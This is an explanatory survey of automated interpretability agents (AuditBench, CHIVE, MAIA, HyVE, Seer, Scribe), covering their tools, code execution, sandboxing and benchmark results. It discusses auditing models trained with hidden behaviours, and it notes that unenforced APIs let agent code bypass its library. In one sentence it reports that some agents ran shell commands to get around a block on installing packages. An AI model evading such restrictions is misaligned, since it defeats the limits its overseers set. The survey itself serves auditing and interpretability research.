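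The readings usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the selected readings from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only three cases. Reading the output of head 9.9 without patching it has the same limitation.

Karvonen and colleagues excluded steering, activation patching and prompt edits from the predictors' tools, because a predictor could use them to run or approximate the experiment it was supposed to predict. Their result therefore applies only to tools that read activations. CHIVE's investigator does intervene. It can measure these effects directly with little more than one function, which resamples the target on an edited prompt.

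Barez and colleagues cite this study when they write that current mechanistic tools give interpretability agents no clear gains. Their wording is broader than the evidence, which covers three reading tools and one kind of prediction.

### Why the results depend on the target

The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests on models with implanted behaviours. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that training a model to have such a behaviour leaves unusual traces in its activations. For example, if a model has been trained to conceal a secret word, an investigator can find the word by looking for a concept that is active at the start of a reply but appears nowhere in the conversation. In the Twitch example, the cause was in the prompt, so a predictor could find it without a tool.

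Sheshadri and colleagues' activation tools helped most on models trained on documents. They took the idea of training on documents from earlier work on the target model in Anthropic's 2025 test, which may explain why interpretability tools were key in that test.

Sheshadri and colleagues think the hardest part of an investigation is coming up with the right hypothesis, while Karvonen and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of choosing between hypotheses. To support their view, Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour, but not its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. In every case, each model named the published cause among its first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of samples. The descriptions came from people who already knew the causes, which may have made the causes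 easier to guess.

Both views can be right because the tasks differ. AuditBench's investigator does not know which behaviour it is looking for, whereas CHIVE's predictor starts with a known behaviour and a proposed cause. A tool that suggests where to look could therefore help the investigator without helping the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also note that most of CHIVE's behaviours are fairly simple, and that more sophisticated behaviours may be easier to recognise in activations. Until there is evidence for this, they recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only.

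### Would agents do better with their own code?

AuditBench and CHIVE show that an extra tool may not help an agent and can make it perform worse. Neither study compared agents that write their own analyses with agents that do not, so the results do not show whether open code execution, which offers even more options, would be worse still.

AuditBench gives some reasons to expect open code execution to hurt an agent's performance and others to expect it to help. An agent that ignores a ready-made text-completion function may not think to write a better one, and an agent that struggles with one tool's output could easily write code that produces more output than it can interpret. On the other hand, Haiku's three most successful tools generate varied prompts and run them in a batch, which an agent could do with a short program. With access to the model's activations, the agent could also apply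 a sparse autoencoder to a conversation with a supposed Anthropic employee instead of relying on 50 generic prompts.

The answer probably also depends on the agent's underlying model. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that agents may need ready-made batch tools less as they improve. CHIVE's stronger predictors still gained nothing from reading activations, but they had no opportunity to write their own experiments.

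Researchers could test this directly with AuditBench's targets. One group of agents would have the existing batch tool for text completion, and the other would have a Python interpreter and a function that completes one text at a time. Both groups would have the same backbone, token budget and limit on the number of responses from the target. If the second group matched the first, that would show that agents can build the batch tool for themselves. If its success rate stayed near 35 per cent, the advantage would come from the work the designers had already done.

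## Programs written over a fixed tool library

AuditBench's most successful tools each did a whole batch of work in one call, which their designers had written in advance. An agent that writes programs can build its own batches from simpler functions. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an early agent of this kind. MAIA ran on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, and studied single neurons in image-recognition networks. Its scores are now mainly of historical interest because much stronger models exist, but its design still shows what programs add to a list of functions.

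### The System and Tools classes

MAIA's library consists of two Python classes. The System class runs the neuron under study on images that MAIA provides. For each image, it returns the neuron's highest activation and a copy of the image that darkens everything except the regions that activated the neuron.

The Tools class supplies the images and helps MAIA interpret the results.

| Function | What it does |
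|---|---|
| `dataset_exemplars` | Finds the 15 photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, that activate the neuron most |
| `text2image` | Generates images from written prompts with Stable Diffusion v1.5 |
| `edit_images` | Generates images from prompts, then changes each one as instructed with InstructPix2Pix |
| `describe_images` | Asks a new instance of GPT-4V to describe the highlighted region of each image |
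| `summarize_images` | Asks a new instance of GPT-4V what the highlighted regions have in common |
| `log_experiment` | Saves the results so that MAIA can use them in later experiments |

The two description functions use a new instance of GPT-4V, without MAIA's hypotheses in its context, so that those hypotheses don't bias the descriptions.

A program that uses only these functions still can't run some experiments. In the published documentation, `edit_images` starts from a written prompt, so MAIA can't change one thing in a real photograph that activated the neuron. It has to generate a similar picture and edit that instead.

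### One program, from prompt to next hypothesis

Suppose the 15 photographs for a neuron mostly show dogs wearing bow ties. The neuron might respond to bow ties, or to dogs in clothes. MAIA could distinguish between these hypotheses with the program below, which is based on the documented functions. The neuron and its activations are illustrative.

```python
def run_experiment(system, tools):
    prompts = ["a dog wearing a bow tie",
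               "a child wearing a bow tie"]
    edits = ["replace the bow tie with a plain collar",
             "replace the bow tie with a plain shirt"]
    images, titles = tools.edit_images(prompts, edits)
    activations, masked = system.neuron(images)
    notes = tools.describe_images(masked, titles)
    tools.log_experiment(activations, masked, titles, notes)
```

Stable Diffusion draws the dog and the child, and InstructPix2Pix makes an edited copy of each. The target model then processes all four images. The neuron's activation might be 9 for the dog and 8 for the child when they have the bow tie, and 2 for both when they don't. The new instance of GPT-4V describes the highlighted regions, and the last line saves everything for MAIA to read.

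These results suggest that the neuron responds to bow ties rather than to dogs in clothes, because the activation depends on the bow tie and barely changes with the wearer. MAIA would then revise its hypotheses, since the neuron might respond only to bow ties or to anything tied around a neck. The next program could try neckties, scarves and ribbons.

The edits intervene on the input, so they test what the neuron responds to. Testing what the neuron contributes to the network's answer would require patching or ablating it, and the library has no function for either.

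With structured tool calls, GPT-4V would have had to request the images and the activations in separate steps.

### How good the explanations were

Rott Shaham and colleagues first tested MAIA on 85 synthetic neurons, which they built from an object detector so that they knew the right answer for each. Some of the neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, and some to one concept only when another is present. Human judges saw the right answer and two candidate labels, and chose the label that matched it better. They preferred MAIA's labels to those of MILAN, an earlier captioning model that runs no experiments, in 73 per cent of trials, and to those of human experts using the same library in 53 per cent.

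The second figure is effectively a tie. The experts labelled only a quarter of the neurons, about 21, and ten judges made each comparison. Even if all of these roughly 210 choices were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so the published margin of 0.1 points is far too small.

Expert descriptions did better than MAIA's in a different test, on real neurons from three networks: ResNet-152, an image classifier; CLIP, which matches images with text; and DINO, which learns from unlabelled images. People read a description of a neuron and guessed which of four sets of images activated it strongly. For ResNet-152, they were right 79 per cent of the time with MAIA's descriptions and 85 per cent with the experts'. The figures were 65 and 70 per cent for CLIP, and 67 and 81 per cent for DINO.

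Rott Shaham and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn each label into prompts for images that should activate the neuron and images that should not. They generated the images with DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, and measured the neuron's activations. MAIA's labels did better than MILAN's on all three networks. They were clearly ahead of labels from CLIP-Dissect, another automatic method that does not use an agent, only on DINO. The average difference in activation between the two kinds of image was slightly smaller for MAIA than for CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-152 (2.17 against 2.23) and CLIP (1.66 against 1.81).

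MAIA's accuracy on the same test fell when Rott Shaham and colleagues removed either the ImageNet search or the ability to generate images. When they replaced Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3, accuracy rose on average, increasing on ResNet-152 and CLIP but falling slightly on DINO. They conclude that MAIA is limited more by its tools than by its ability to use them. But DALL-E 3 also generated the test images, so part of the gain may come from MAIA experimenting with the same kind of image used in the test. Sheshadri and colleagues later found the opposite problem in AuditBench, where tools that produced good evidence often failed to help the agent.

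MAIA's most practical result comes from a classifier that had learned to rely on image backgrounds. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained the classifier, a ResNet-18, to recognise four dog breeds from images in which each breed usually appears against the same background. The pairings change in the test images, so a network that relies on backgrounds does badly. The researchers picked 50 informative neurons using ℓ1 regularisation, which pushes most of a classifier's weights to zero. MAIA then examined each neuron and kept 22 that seemed to respond to one breed regardless of background.

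| Neurons that the final classifier uses | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.731 |
| The 50 from the statistical method | 0.779 |
| 22 from the same method | 0.757 |
| 23 that people selected from MILAN's captions | 0.786 |
| 23 that people selected from GPT-4V's captions | 0.690 |
| The 22 that MAIA selected | 0.837 |
| 22 from the statistical method, using images with balanced backgrounds | 0.865 |

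The statistical method accounts for some of the rise from 0.731 to 0.837, since its 50 neurons already reach 0.779. MAIA's experiments seem to account for the rest. When GPT-4V captioned the same neurons from their top images, its captions led to a worse selection than MAIA's, probably because a neuron can respond to a dog in every top image and still depend on the beach behind it. The comparison slightly favors MAIA, since Rott Shaham and colleagues told it to look for this problem and listed the possible backgrounds. It also covers only one selection of neurons on one artificial dataset.

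MAIA often drew conclusions from too few images. In one run, it generated a single underwater scene that activated the neuron more than any ImageNet photograph had. It then gave a label specific to that scene, when it should have tested whether something more general was responsible. An instruction to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in earlier experiments may have encouraged this. Low activations are also evidence, and the two in the bow-tie example make up half of the evidence there.

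The image tools also failed at times, for example by leaving in an object that MAIA had tried to replace, and these failures sometimes led MAIA to a wrong label. Rott Shaham and colleagues conclude that MAIA still needs human supervision.

### Patching 144 heads on 20 prompt pairs

Programs are most useful when an experiment has many similar parts. Suppose an agent wants to know which attention heads in GPT-2 small matter for the task in the opening example. The model has 12 × 12 = 144 heads. To patch each of them separately on 20 pairs of sentences, the agent needs

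144 × 20 = 2,880 patched runs.

In this example, each run processes one sentence, patches one head at the final token, and returns a single number, the change in the difference between two logits. The software also runs each clean and each counterfactual sentence once and saves the results, which adds 40 runs. The sentence pairs are already in memory. A single-run request takes 60 tokens to write, and its result takes 40 tokens to read. These token counts are rough guesses, but the designs differ enough that better guesses would not change their order.

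| Design | Requests from the backbone | Approximate tokens written and read | What the backbone sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run structured calls | 2,880 | 288,000 | Every result |
| Prepared batch tool | 1 | 1,500 | 144 averages, one for each head |
| Program with two nested loops | 1 | 200 | Whatever the program prints |

GPT-2 does the same work in all three designs, so the savings are in the backbone's work, and they are larger than the table shows. If the agent sends its single-run requests one at a time, the backbone must reprocess the growing conversation for each one. That comes to about 415 million input tokens in total, although providers usually charge less for repeated text. For comparison, Haklay and colleagues' agent averaged 14.2 calls per component.

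Sending many tool calls at once helps, but a model may leave some out. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test in which Claude Sonnet 5 reliably made every call when a task needed up to 70 in parallel. At 72 it made the full set in 75 per cent of cases, and at 100 it never did, although GPT-5.6 Sol still made all 100. At 70 calls a round, the patching study would take 42 rounds.

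The program is short:

```python
heads = [(layer, head) for layer in range(12) for head in range(12)]
effects = {}
for pair in pairs:
    for head in heads:
        effects[pair, head] = patch(pair, head)
```

A few more lines would rank the heads and print the top ten. The designer only needs to supply `patch`, which handles one head and one pair.

The prepared batch tool is almost as efficient, but its designer has to decide in advance how to summarise the results. For example, one head might change the result by −0.20 on two of the 20 pairs and have no effect on the others, while another changes it by −0.02 on every pair. The first head may respond to a particular name or word order, which would be worth following up, but both heads average −0.02, so a tool that returns only averages would hide the difference. A tool could return all 2,880 results instead, but the backbone would have to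 read them. With its default settings, Haklay and colleagues' patching function would return 28,800 changes in probability.

A program can keep all 2,880 numbers in memory and print only the heads whose effects vary most between pairs.

Mistakes are harder to notice when the backbone doesn't receive the individual results. If the final word, "to", is token 13 in most sentences but token 12 in a few, a program that always uses position 13 will average measurements from different words, and the result may still look plausible. The agent can guard against this by having the program stop whenever the token at the chosen position is not "to".

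### Code as an action format

Research on language-model agents supports the use of programs, although none of the tests below involves interpretability. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on 82 tasks that typically need several calls to several tools. Each model acted by writing Python, JSON (the usual format for structured tool calls) or text in a fixed format. The strongest model, a preview version of GPT-4, solved 74.4 per cent of the tasks with Python, 53.7 per cent with text and 52.4 per cent with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns on average with Python. Python was best or tied for best for 12 of the 17 models. On simpler tasks that needed only one call, it came first for eight models, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from combining calls.

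A robotics test is closer to MAIA's design. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with the same prepared functions for controlling simulated robots, provided either as tool calls or as Python functions. Across 700 task instances, the success rate was 63.1 per cent with tool calls and 71.7 per cent with programs. On instances that both versions solved, programs cut the average number of model calls from 17.0 to 8.7 and used 65 per cent fewer input tokens.

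The programs also calculated values that no prepared function returned. After the robot dropped a pot, one program fitted a plane to the pot's lid to work out how to turn it upright. An interpretability agent could similarly compute a new statistic from the output of a patching function.

Two features of this test favour programs. The tool-calling version received camera images after every movement, whereas a program received only the images it requested, so some of the token savings come from reading fewer images rather than from combining functions. Both versions had the same limit on model calls but no limit on robot actions, so a program could try more actions. An interpretability comparison would also need to limit the number of runs on the target model.

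Patel and colleagues' results are more mixed. They tested 14 models on 309 function-calling tasks, and programs matched or beat JSON for 11 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2 to 82.8 per cent with programs. But the average across all 14 models was slightly lower with programs (77.0 per cent) than with JSON (78.6 per cent). Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini, often wrote the characters "\n" where a line break belonged, so their longer programs failed with syntax errors. An agent's underlying model therefore has to write working code reliably to benefit from programs.

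Their functions also only repeated back their arguments. When one call depended on the result of another, the model had to work out the intermediate value itself, for example by calculating a circle's circumference in its program. An interpretability agent can't work out an activation this way, so the test is weak evidence of how well programs use real experimental results. Some models also answered questions about the populations of countries from memory, without making the calls. An agent that remembers a published circuit could likewise answer without running the experiments.

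### A vocabulary or a restriction

As with HyVE, only the program that executes MAIA's code can confine that code to the library. A prompt can describe which functions exist and how to use them, but code that goes outside the API can still run unless the executor blocks it.

Rott Shaham and colleagues put the documentation for both classes in MAIA's system prompt and told it to write a single function for each experiment. They ran its code with a Python interpreter. Their paper describes no sandbox or other limit on what the code could do, and their published installation instructions, which have users start MAIA from a notebook or the command line, don't mention one either. On this evidence, only its instructions kept MAIA within the library.

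Every program receives a System object, and the documentation lists `model`, the loaded network itself, among that object's attributes. A program could presumably bypass the library by using `system.model` to reach any layer, switch off the neuron and see how the network's answer changes. An unenforced API also has security consequences, since the code can reach anything else that the interpreter can.

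MAIA might have been able to rebuild a missing function, so the tool-removal results need to be interpreted with some care. Rott Shaham and colleagues don't report MAIA doing this, but a stronger coding model would be more likely to, which would reduce the tool's measured value.

A fixed vocabulary of tools still strongly influences what an agent does. When Rott Shaham and colleagues tried two weaker backbones, Gemini 1.0 Pro and LLaVA-Next, both often copied the examples in the documentation instead of designing experiments. For instance, they generated images of "a dog standing on the grass" regardless of which neuron they were studying. One published example stores its images as `all_image` but then refers to `all_images`, so an exact copy would crash.

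A designer can limit the agent's program to the library's functions for accessing the target model by keeping the model in a separate process and giving the program only stubs, small functions that pass a name and arguments to that process. In the patching example, the agent could still write both loops, because each pass calls `patch` with one head and one pair. It could not patch heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 jointly unless the designer had supplied a function for that.

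A designer who doesn't enforce the API can check afterwards whether the agent kept to it. According to MAIA's documentation, the log includes each experiment's code and output, so a reviewer could search it for uses of `system.model`.

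## Custom Python in an isolated environment

HyVE, Khan and colleagues' agent for explaining circuits, can write interventions that nobody prepared in advance, but its results depend heavily on whether its code works.

### What HyVE starts with

Like Haklay and colleagues' agent, HyVE receives a known circuit and studies its components one at a time. It also gets examples of the target's inputs and outputs, but no description of the task, so it has to work out the task itself. Its prompt includes the roles it has already confirmed for other components.

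Each program can use the target model and helper functions for inspection, ablation and patching. It can also call `tokenize`, which turns the task's symbols into tokens, and `decode`, which turns the model's output back into readable answers.

Every program runs in a fresh subprocess, so it can't use variables from an earlier program. Khan and colleagues describe the subprocess as sandboxed, but they don't say which files or network connections it blocks.

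### One component of frac_prevs

One of the target models, `frac_prevs`, is a two-layer transformer that calculates the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "c", "x", "a", it returns 0, 1/2, 1/3. Its circuit consists of the MLP in layer 0, which marks whether each token is "x", and head 2 in layer 1, which averages the marks. Khan and colleagues published HyVE's investigation of the MLP, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the backbone.

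HyVE first writes an observation plan, which lists the measurements to make and the expected pattern. Interventions are not allowed at this stage. It then writes a program to carry out the plan. Here, the program compared the MLP's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" was about 2.65 away from that for any other token, while the other tokens' outputs were within 0.07 of each other.

From this, HyVE hypothesised that the MLP is a yes-or-no detector for "x" that writes the same signal at every position.

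In its validation plan, HyVE proposed replacing the MLP's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and then doing the reverse. The illustrative program below would run the first half of that test.

```python
clean = tokenize([["c", "x", "a"]])
other = tokenize([["c", "c", "a"]])
site = "blocks.0.hook_mlp_out"
_, saved = model.run_with_cache(other)

def swap(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 2] = saved[site][:, 2]
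    return activation

patched = model.run_with_hooks(clean, fwd_hooks=[(site, swap)])
result = {"before": decode(model(clean)), "after": decode(patched)}
```

The "x" is at position 2 because `tokenize` puts a start marker at position 0. If the hypothesis is right, the answers should change from 0, 1/2, 1/3 to 0, 0, 0, because the head no longer finds an "x" to count. In the published run, the normalised effect was about 0.97 in this direction and 0.99 in the other. A value of 1 presumably means the model behaved as if the token itself had changed.

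HyVE decided that this evidence supported its hypothesis and moved on to the next component. After a refutation, it would have had to explain why the hypothesis failed before proposing another. It can try up to three hypotheses per component and run up to five programs in each stage. If each hypothesis gets its own five attempts, that allows 5 + 3 × 5 = 20 programs per component.

Khan and colleagues give HyVE the benchmark's five role labels only after it has studied every component, so that the labels don't narrow its hypotheses. HyVE correctly labelled the MLP an "indicator" and correctly described the whole task.

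The attention head shows how an explanation can pass a causal test and still be partly wrong. One agent's description said that the head attends preferentially to "x" tokens, when it actually attends equally to every token so far. Suppose k of the first n tokens are "x", and the head gives each "x" w times as much weight as any other token. The average it calculates is then

wk / (wk + n − k),

which equals the correct fraction, k/n, only when w = 1 (or when the tokens are all "x" or none of them are). At the third position of "c", "x", "a", a head that gave "x" triple weight would return 3/5 instead of 1/3. One published validation plan for this head was to ablate it and see whether the running fraction broke. It would break whatever the value of w, so the test couldn't have caught the mistake. A look at the attention pattern could have.

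### Results on 84 circuits

Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on AgenticInterpBench, a benchmark they made from 84 small transformers with 163 components in total. Other researchers had built these transformers. They wrote each task as a short program in RASP, a language for computations that a transformer can perform, and compiled the program into a network. They then retrained the network to have more natural weights while keeping each step of the program in a known component. Khan and colleagues used the programs to label every component by hand, and these labels are the benchmark's correct answers. An agent is less likely to have memorised these circuits than famous ones.

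| Backbone | Correct role labels | Description score | Correct task descriptions | Programs that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The description score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well HyVE explained each component in words. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged these descriptions, and the lower of their two scores counted. The two models also judged the task descriptions.

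The role labels are fairly easy to guess, so the 79 per cent score is less impressive than it looks. Three of the five labels apply only to MLPs and two only to attention heads, and HyVE has access to the component's type. Of the 163 components, 72 are MLPs labelled "mapper" and 32 are heads labelled "aggregator". Labelling every MLP "mapper" and every head "aggregator" would score 104 out of 163, or 64 per cent, without running anything, and Qwen scores only slightly higher. The description scores are a better measure of how far HyVE is from reliable explanations.

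Task accuracy has a different weakness, which is that an agent could describe the task correctly after misunderstanding the components. When HyVE writes its final task description, it can use the input-output examples as well as its findings, and it is instructed to trust the examples if the two conflict. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, Gemini still got 69 per cent of the tasks right.

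A complete run over the benchmark cost an estimated $34 with Gemini, $77 with GPT-5.4 and $148 with Claude.

### When the code fails

GPT-5.4's validation plans were rated highest, but almost half of its programs crashed. Human raters gave its plans an average of 1.71 out of 2, compared with 1.41 for Gemini, 1.24 for Claude and 0.71 for Qwen. These ratings cover only 17 components, and the two raters often disagreed, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

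A good plan produces no evidence if its code doesn't run. This probably explains why validation helped GPT-5.4 so little. Removing the validation stage lowered task accuracy by 14 percentage points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4. (It also made almost no difference with Qwen, whose plans were poor to begin with.)

If the crashes were random, a success rate of 52 per cent would mean that five attempts in a row failed only about 2.5 per cent of the time (0.48⁵). Yet GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini did, which Khan and colleagues attribute to failed validation code. The failures therefore probably came in clusters, with the agent repeating a mistake or misinterpreting the error message. Some tests may also have needed more than one working program.

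The most common errors were ordinary programming mistakes. Agents got the shapes of tensors (the arrays that hold activations) wrong, misused the helper functions or TransformerLens, and forgot to account for the start marker. In `frac_prevs`, the model processes four tokens for "c", "x", "a", including the start marker, but `decode` leaves out the marker and returns three answers. A program that matches the answers to the activations one by one will either crash or match the wrong ones. Agents also failed to store their output in the `result` variable, which HyVE requires.

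Some mistakes don't cause a crash. If the program above patched position 1 instead of position 2, it would replace the output for one "c" with the output for another "c", and nothing would change. The program would count as successful, but its result would appear to refute a correct hypothesis. The rates in the table therefore overstate how often the code did what the agent intended.

HyVE must return either "support" or "refute", even if its test did not run properly. After the fifth attempt it has to decide from whatever evidence it has, and its instructions favour "refute" when the result is ambiguous. A coding error could therefore lead HyVE to discard a correct hypothesis and then invent a reason why it was wrong. A third verdict for tests that did not run properly would be an easy improvement.

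Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed experiments visible to human reviewers. They also suggest that more constrained helper functions could reduce coding errors. For example, a helper that took a token's text instead of its position would prevent the start-marker mistake. Such helpers would bring HyVE closer to a fixed experiment API.

### A backup head in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit from Meta's Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, A + B + C. Here HyVE ran an experiment that Haklay and colleagues' agent could not have run on GPT-2's name movers.

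With Claude as the backbone, HyVE found that head 16.1 attends to C and hypothesised that it is the main route by which C reaches the end of the prompt. Ablating the head had no effect on accuracy, so HyVE rejected the hypothesis. It then proposed that 16.1 is a backup for heads 15.3 and 15.31, and tested this by ablating all three. Accuracy was much lower than when only 15.3 and 15.31 were ablated, so HyVE accepted the new explanation.

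The researchers' own measurements agree. On 99 sums that Llama normally gets right, accuracy was 41 per cent with heads 15.3 and 15.31 ablated. It fell to 12 per cent when head 16.1 was ablated too. A function that ablates one head at a time would have returned only the first result, which is misleading.

Human raters judged Claude's descriptions correct for eight of the ten components and partly correct for the other two. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had the highest task accuracy on the benchmark, got one right and two partly right, often because it treated logit-lens readings as proof of a causal role. For example, the correct answer is among the logit lens's top five tokens for the last layer's MLP in 57 per cent of prompts, but ablating that MLP lowers accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Being able to write a better test in custom code helps an agent only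 if its backbone model can identify when one is needed.

### HyVE against Claude Code

Khan and colleagues tested whether HyVE's fixed stages were useful by comparing HyVE with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and started with the same information, but Claude Code could work in any order.

HyVE and Claude Code both scored 0.767 on task accuracy. HyVE did better on role labels and descriptions, and 94 per cent of its programs ran without error, compared with 69 per cent for Claude Code. Claude Code ran a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In another 12 it relied on observation alone, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model.

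Those four cases show why equal task accuracy doesn't mean equally good interpretability research. A person could describe `frac_prevs` from a few examples without knowing that the model has an MLP. The scores also vary between runs. Over three runs on the same 31 tasks with this backbone, HyVE averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so this variation could easily obscure a difference of a few points in a single comparison.

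HyVE and Claude Code could both write any Python they wanted, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of open access. The main difference was the workflow. HyVE's instructions require at least one causal intervention in every validation stage, while Claude Code could decide when to answer. The comparison shows that a capable model often skips causal tests when its instructions don't require them.

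The comparison with Claude Code doesn't show that HyVE's whole structure is necessary. Khan and colleagues could have added one sentence to Claude Code's instructions telling it to intervene on each component before answering. If that closed the gap in role labels and descriptions, the separate stages would add little. If Claude Code complied but still gave worse explanations, the stages would probably be helping in some other way, for example by making the agent commit to a prediction before it sees the result.

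### Varying access alone

No published interpretability experiment appears to have kept the backbone and the workflow fixed and changed only the agent's access. The closest test uses ordinary software tasks. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with three sets of tools: the agent's default set, a shell without the file-editing tools, and a single tool for running Python and shell code. The agents worked on 93 computing tasks and 100 tasks that involve fixing existing software.

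The choice of tools changed pass rates by less than 3 percentage points for each combination of agent and task type, but it had a larger effect on cost. Compared with the cheaper of the other two tool sets, the single code tool ranged from 25 per cent cheaper, for Claude on computing tasks, to 14 per cent more expensive, for Claude on software fixes, though the 14 per cent difference was not statistically significant.

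We can learn little about fixed experiment APIs from these results, because all three sets let the agent run code. An agent that can run code can edit a file with a script even if it has no file-editing tool, but with a fixed API, an agent whose only patching function handles one head cannot get around that limit.

Yang and colleagues' code tool keeps variables in memory between calls, and they report that most of the savings from combining steps into one script would disappear if it didn't. HyVE instead runs each program in a fresh subprocess, so the agent has to repeat its setup every time, which gives it more chances to make a mistake. But this also prevents a forgotten variable from an earlier experiment from affecting a later one.

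*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) instead compared ten agents with the same access. Each agent searched a sparse autoencoder's 131,072 features for the one that best represents a concept, such as Portuguese text. The agents had no internet access and could query the autoencoder only through one function, which takes up to 64 texts and returns the features' activations and ranks.

The features chosen by the best agents separated texts about the concept from other texts almost as well as features chosen by experts, scoring up to 92.9 out of 100 against the experts' 98.9. The gap was much larger when the researchers used the features to steer the model, with a top score of 31.5 against 57.8. The function only measures activations, so the agents could not test steering before choosing features, but Tan and colleagues treat the steering result as a weakness of the agents. Some of the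 experts' features came from public collections of steering examples. Giving half of the agents a steering function would show how much of the gap comes from the interface.

A similar experiment with HyVE would keep its stages, prompts and backbone the same and change only what it can submit. One version could call the helper functions one at a time, another could combine them in programs, and a third could also use the model directly. Some of the circuits would need to have backup heads, because the third version's main advantage is that it can run tests the helpers don't cover.

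### Seer

Seer, an open-source library for building environments for interpretability agents, already has most of the parts for such an experiment. According to its page on the funding site Manifund, Arya Jakkli is its main author, and it builds on Scribe, a notebook tool from the company Goodfire.

A researcher writes a short Python file listing the models, software packages, code repositories and type of graphics processor (GPU) for the environment. Seer then creates the environment on Modal, a cloud computing service. The agent, Claude by default, runs on the researcher's computer and sends code to a notebook in the cloud. The notebook keeps variables between steps, and the researcher can watch it as the agent works. Seer's developers say that a typical experiment takes 10 to 60 minutes on a GPU that costs about $1 to $2 an hour.

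In one Seer example, the agent investigates a version of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers trained to secretly assume its user is female. Seer loads the model but hides its name from the agent, because the name would give the answer away. It also supplies functions for reading the model's activations and steering it. The agent can build a steering direction from two contrasting texts and test whether it changes the model's behaviour. It can also edit the supplied functions or write new ones.

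Seer can also restrict an agent. According to Seer's *Scoped Sandbox usage*, the researcher writes a file of functions and marks the ones the agent may call. The model stays in the cloud, and only the functions' results come back. Seer can present these functions as structured tool calls or as a library that the agent imports into its own programs. An agent could also use the same functions in the ordinary notebook, which would make three levels of access. The developers list comparing "tool access patterns" as a use for Seer, but their documentation contains case studies and no such comparison.

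The restricted version protects the model more than it protects the researcher, because the agent still runs on the researcher's computer and the list of functions doesn't limit what it can do there. Seer also has a local mode for studying models over the internet. In that mode, the agent's code runs on the researcher's computer with no isolation.

The ordinary notebook is separate from the researcher's computer, but it can still access the internet. Modal's *Networking and security* states that its sandboxes can connect to any public address by default, and that setting `block_network=True` stops this. Seer's documented settings don't include that option, so a researcher who wants a notebook without internet access would have to modify the library, which its developers encourage.

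## Notebooks, shells and internet access

Seer's notebook builds on Scribe, an agent that Goodfire made for its own interpretability research. According to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent* (2025), the biggest lesson from using such agents was to give them direct access to a notebook that stays running.

### Loading the model once

A notebook consists of cells of code that share one Python process. An agent can load the target model in the first cell, save some activations in the second and analyse them in the third. If the third cell crashes, the agent can fix and rerun it with the model and activations still in memory. Most coding agents at the time ran complete scripts, and a script that crashed on its last line had to be rerun from the beginning.

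Suppose the setup takes s minutes, the analysis takes r minutes, and the agent needs n attempts to get the analysis right. The script repeats the setup on every attempt, so it takes n(s + r) minutes, while the notebook runs the setup once and takes s + nr. If a large model needs four minutes to load and the agent makes five attempts at a half-minute analysis, the script takes 22.5 minutes and the notebook takes 6.5. The difference is small for GPT-2 small, which loads in seconds, and a careful agent could reduce the difference for larger models by having its script save the activations to a file.

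Scribe's agent submits each cell through a tool call and gets back the text, error message or image that the cell produces. It can therefore look at its own plots, and a researcher can discuss the results with it after every few cells.

A shell gives the agent commands for the whole machine. It is better suited to managing files and starting long training jobs, but every script that the agent starts from it gets a new Python process. The two overlap, because a notebook cell can also run shell commands. (Some of Goodfire's agents used this to get around a block on installing packages.)

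Because a notebook keeps everything in memory, a mistake in one cell can affect later ones. If a cell attaches an ablation to the model and never removes it, every later cell measures the ablated model, and nothing in the later cells' code shows this.

### What Scribe found

In an early test, Goodfire gave Scribe example code for loading Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, along with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for it and a dataset containing the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*. Goodfire asked it to "find interesting SAE features" related to known biology. Scribe reported several, including feature 2812, which is active on the genes for ribosomal RNA, part of the machinery that makes proteins. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, had already found this feature and included it in the Evo 2 preprint.

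The match is good evidence that an agent given a very broad instruction can load a model and work through to a correct biological label. It is weaker evidence of discovery, because Goodfire does not say whether Scribe could have seen the preprint or how many of its other feature labels were correct.

In another task, Scribe got a short description of how to steer Flux, an image generator. Scribe took the difference between Flux's activations for smiling and frowning faces and added it to the activations for new images. Goodfire reports that this worked and shows the resulting images, but gives no measurement of how well.

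Goodfire selected these examples and does not report how often Scribe failed at similar tasks. It also published a set of interpretability tasks for agents with notebooks, including discovering circuits and analyzing linear probes. It warns that these "aren't formal benchmarks", because nobody has audited them rigorously and an agent can lose marks for formatting its answer wrongly.

### Silico

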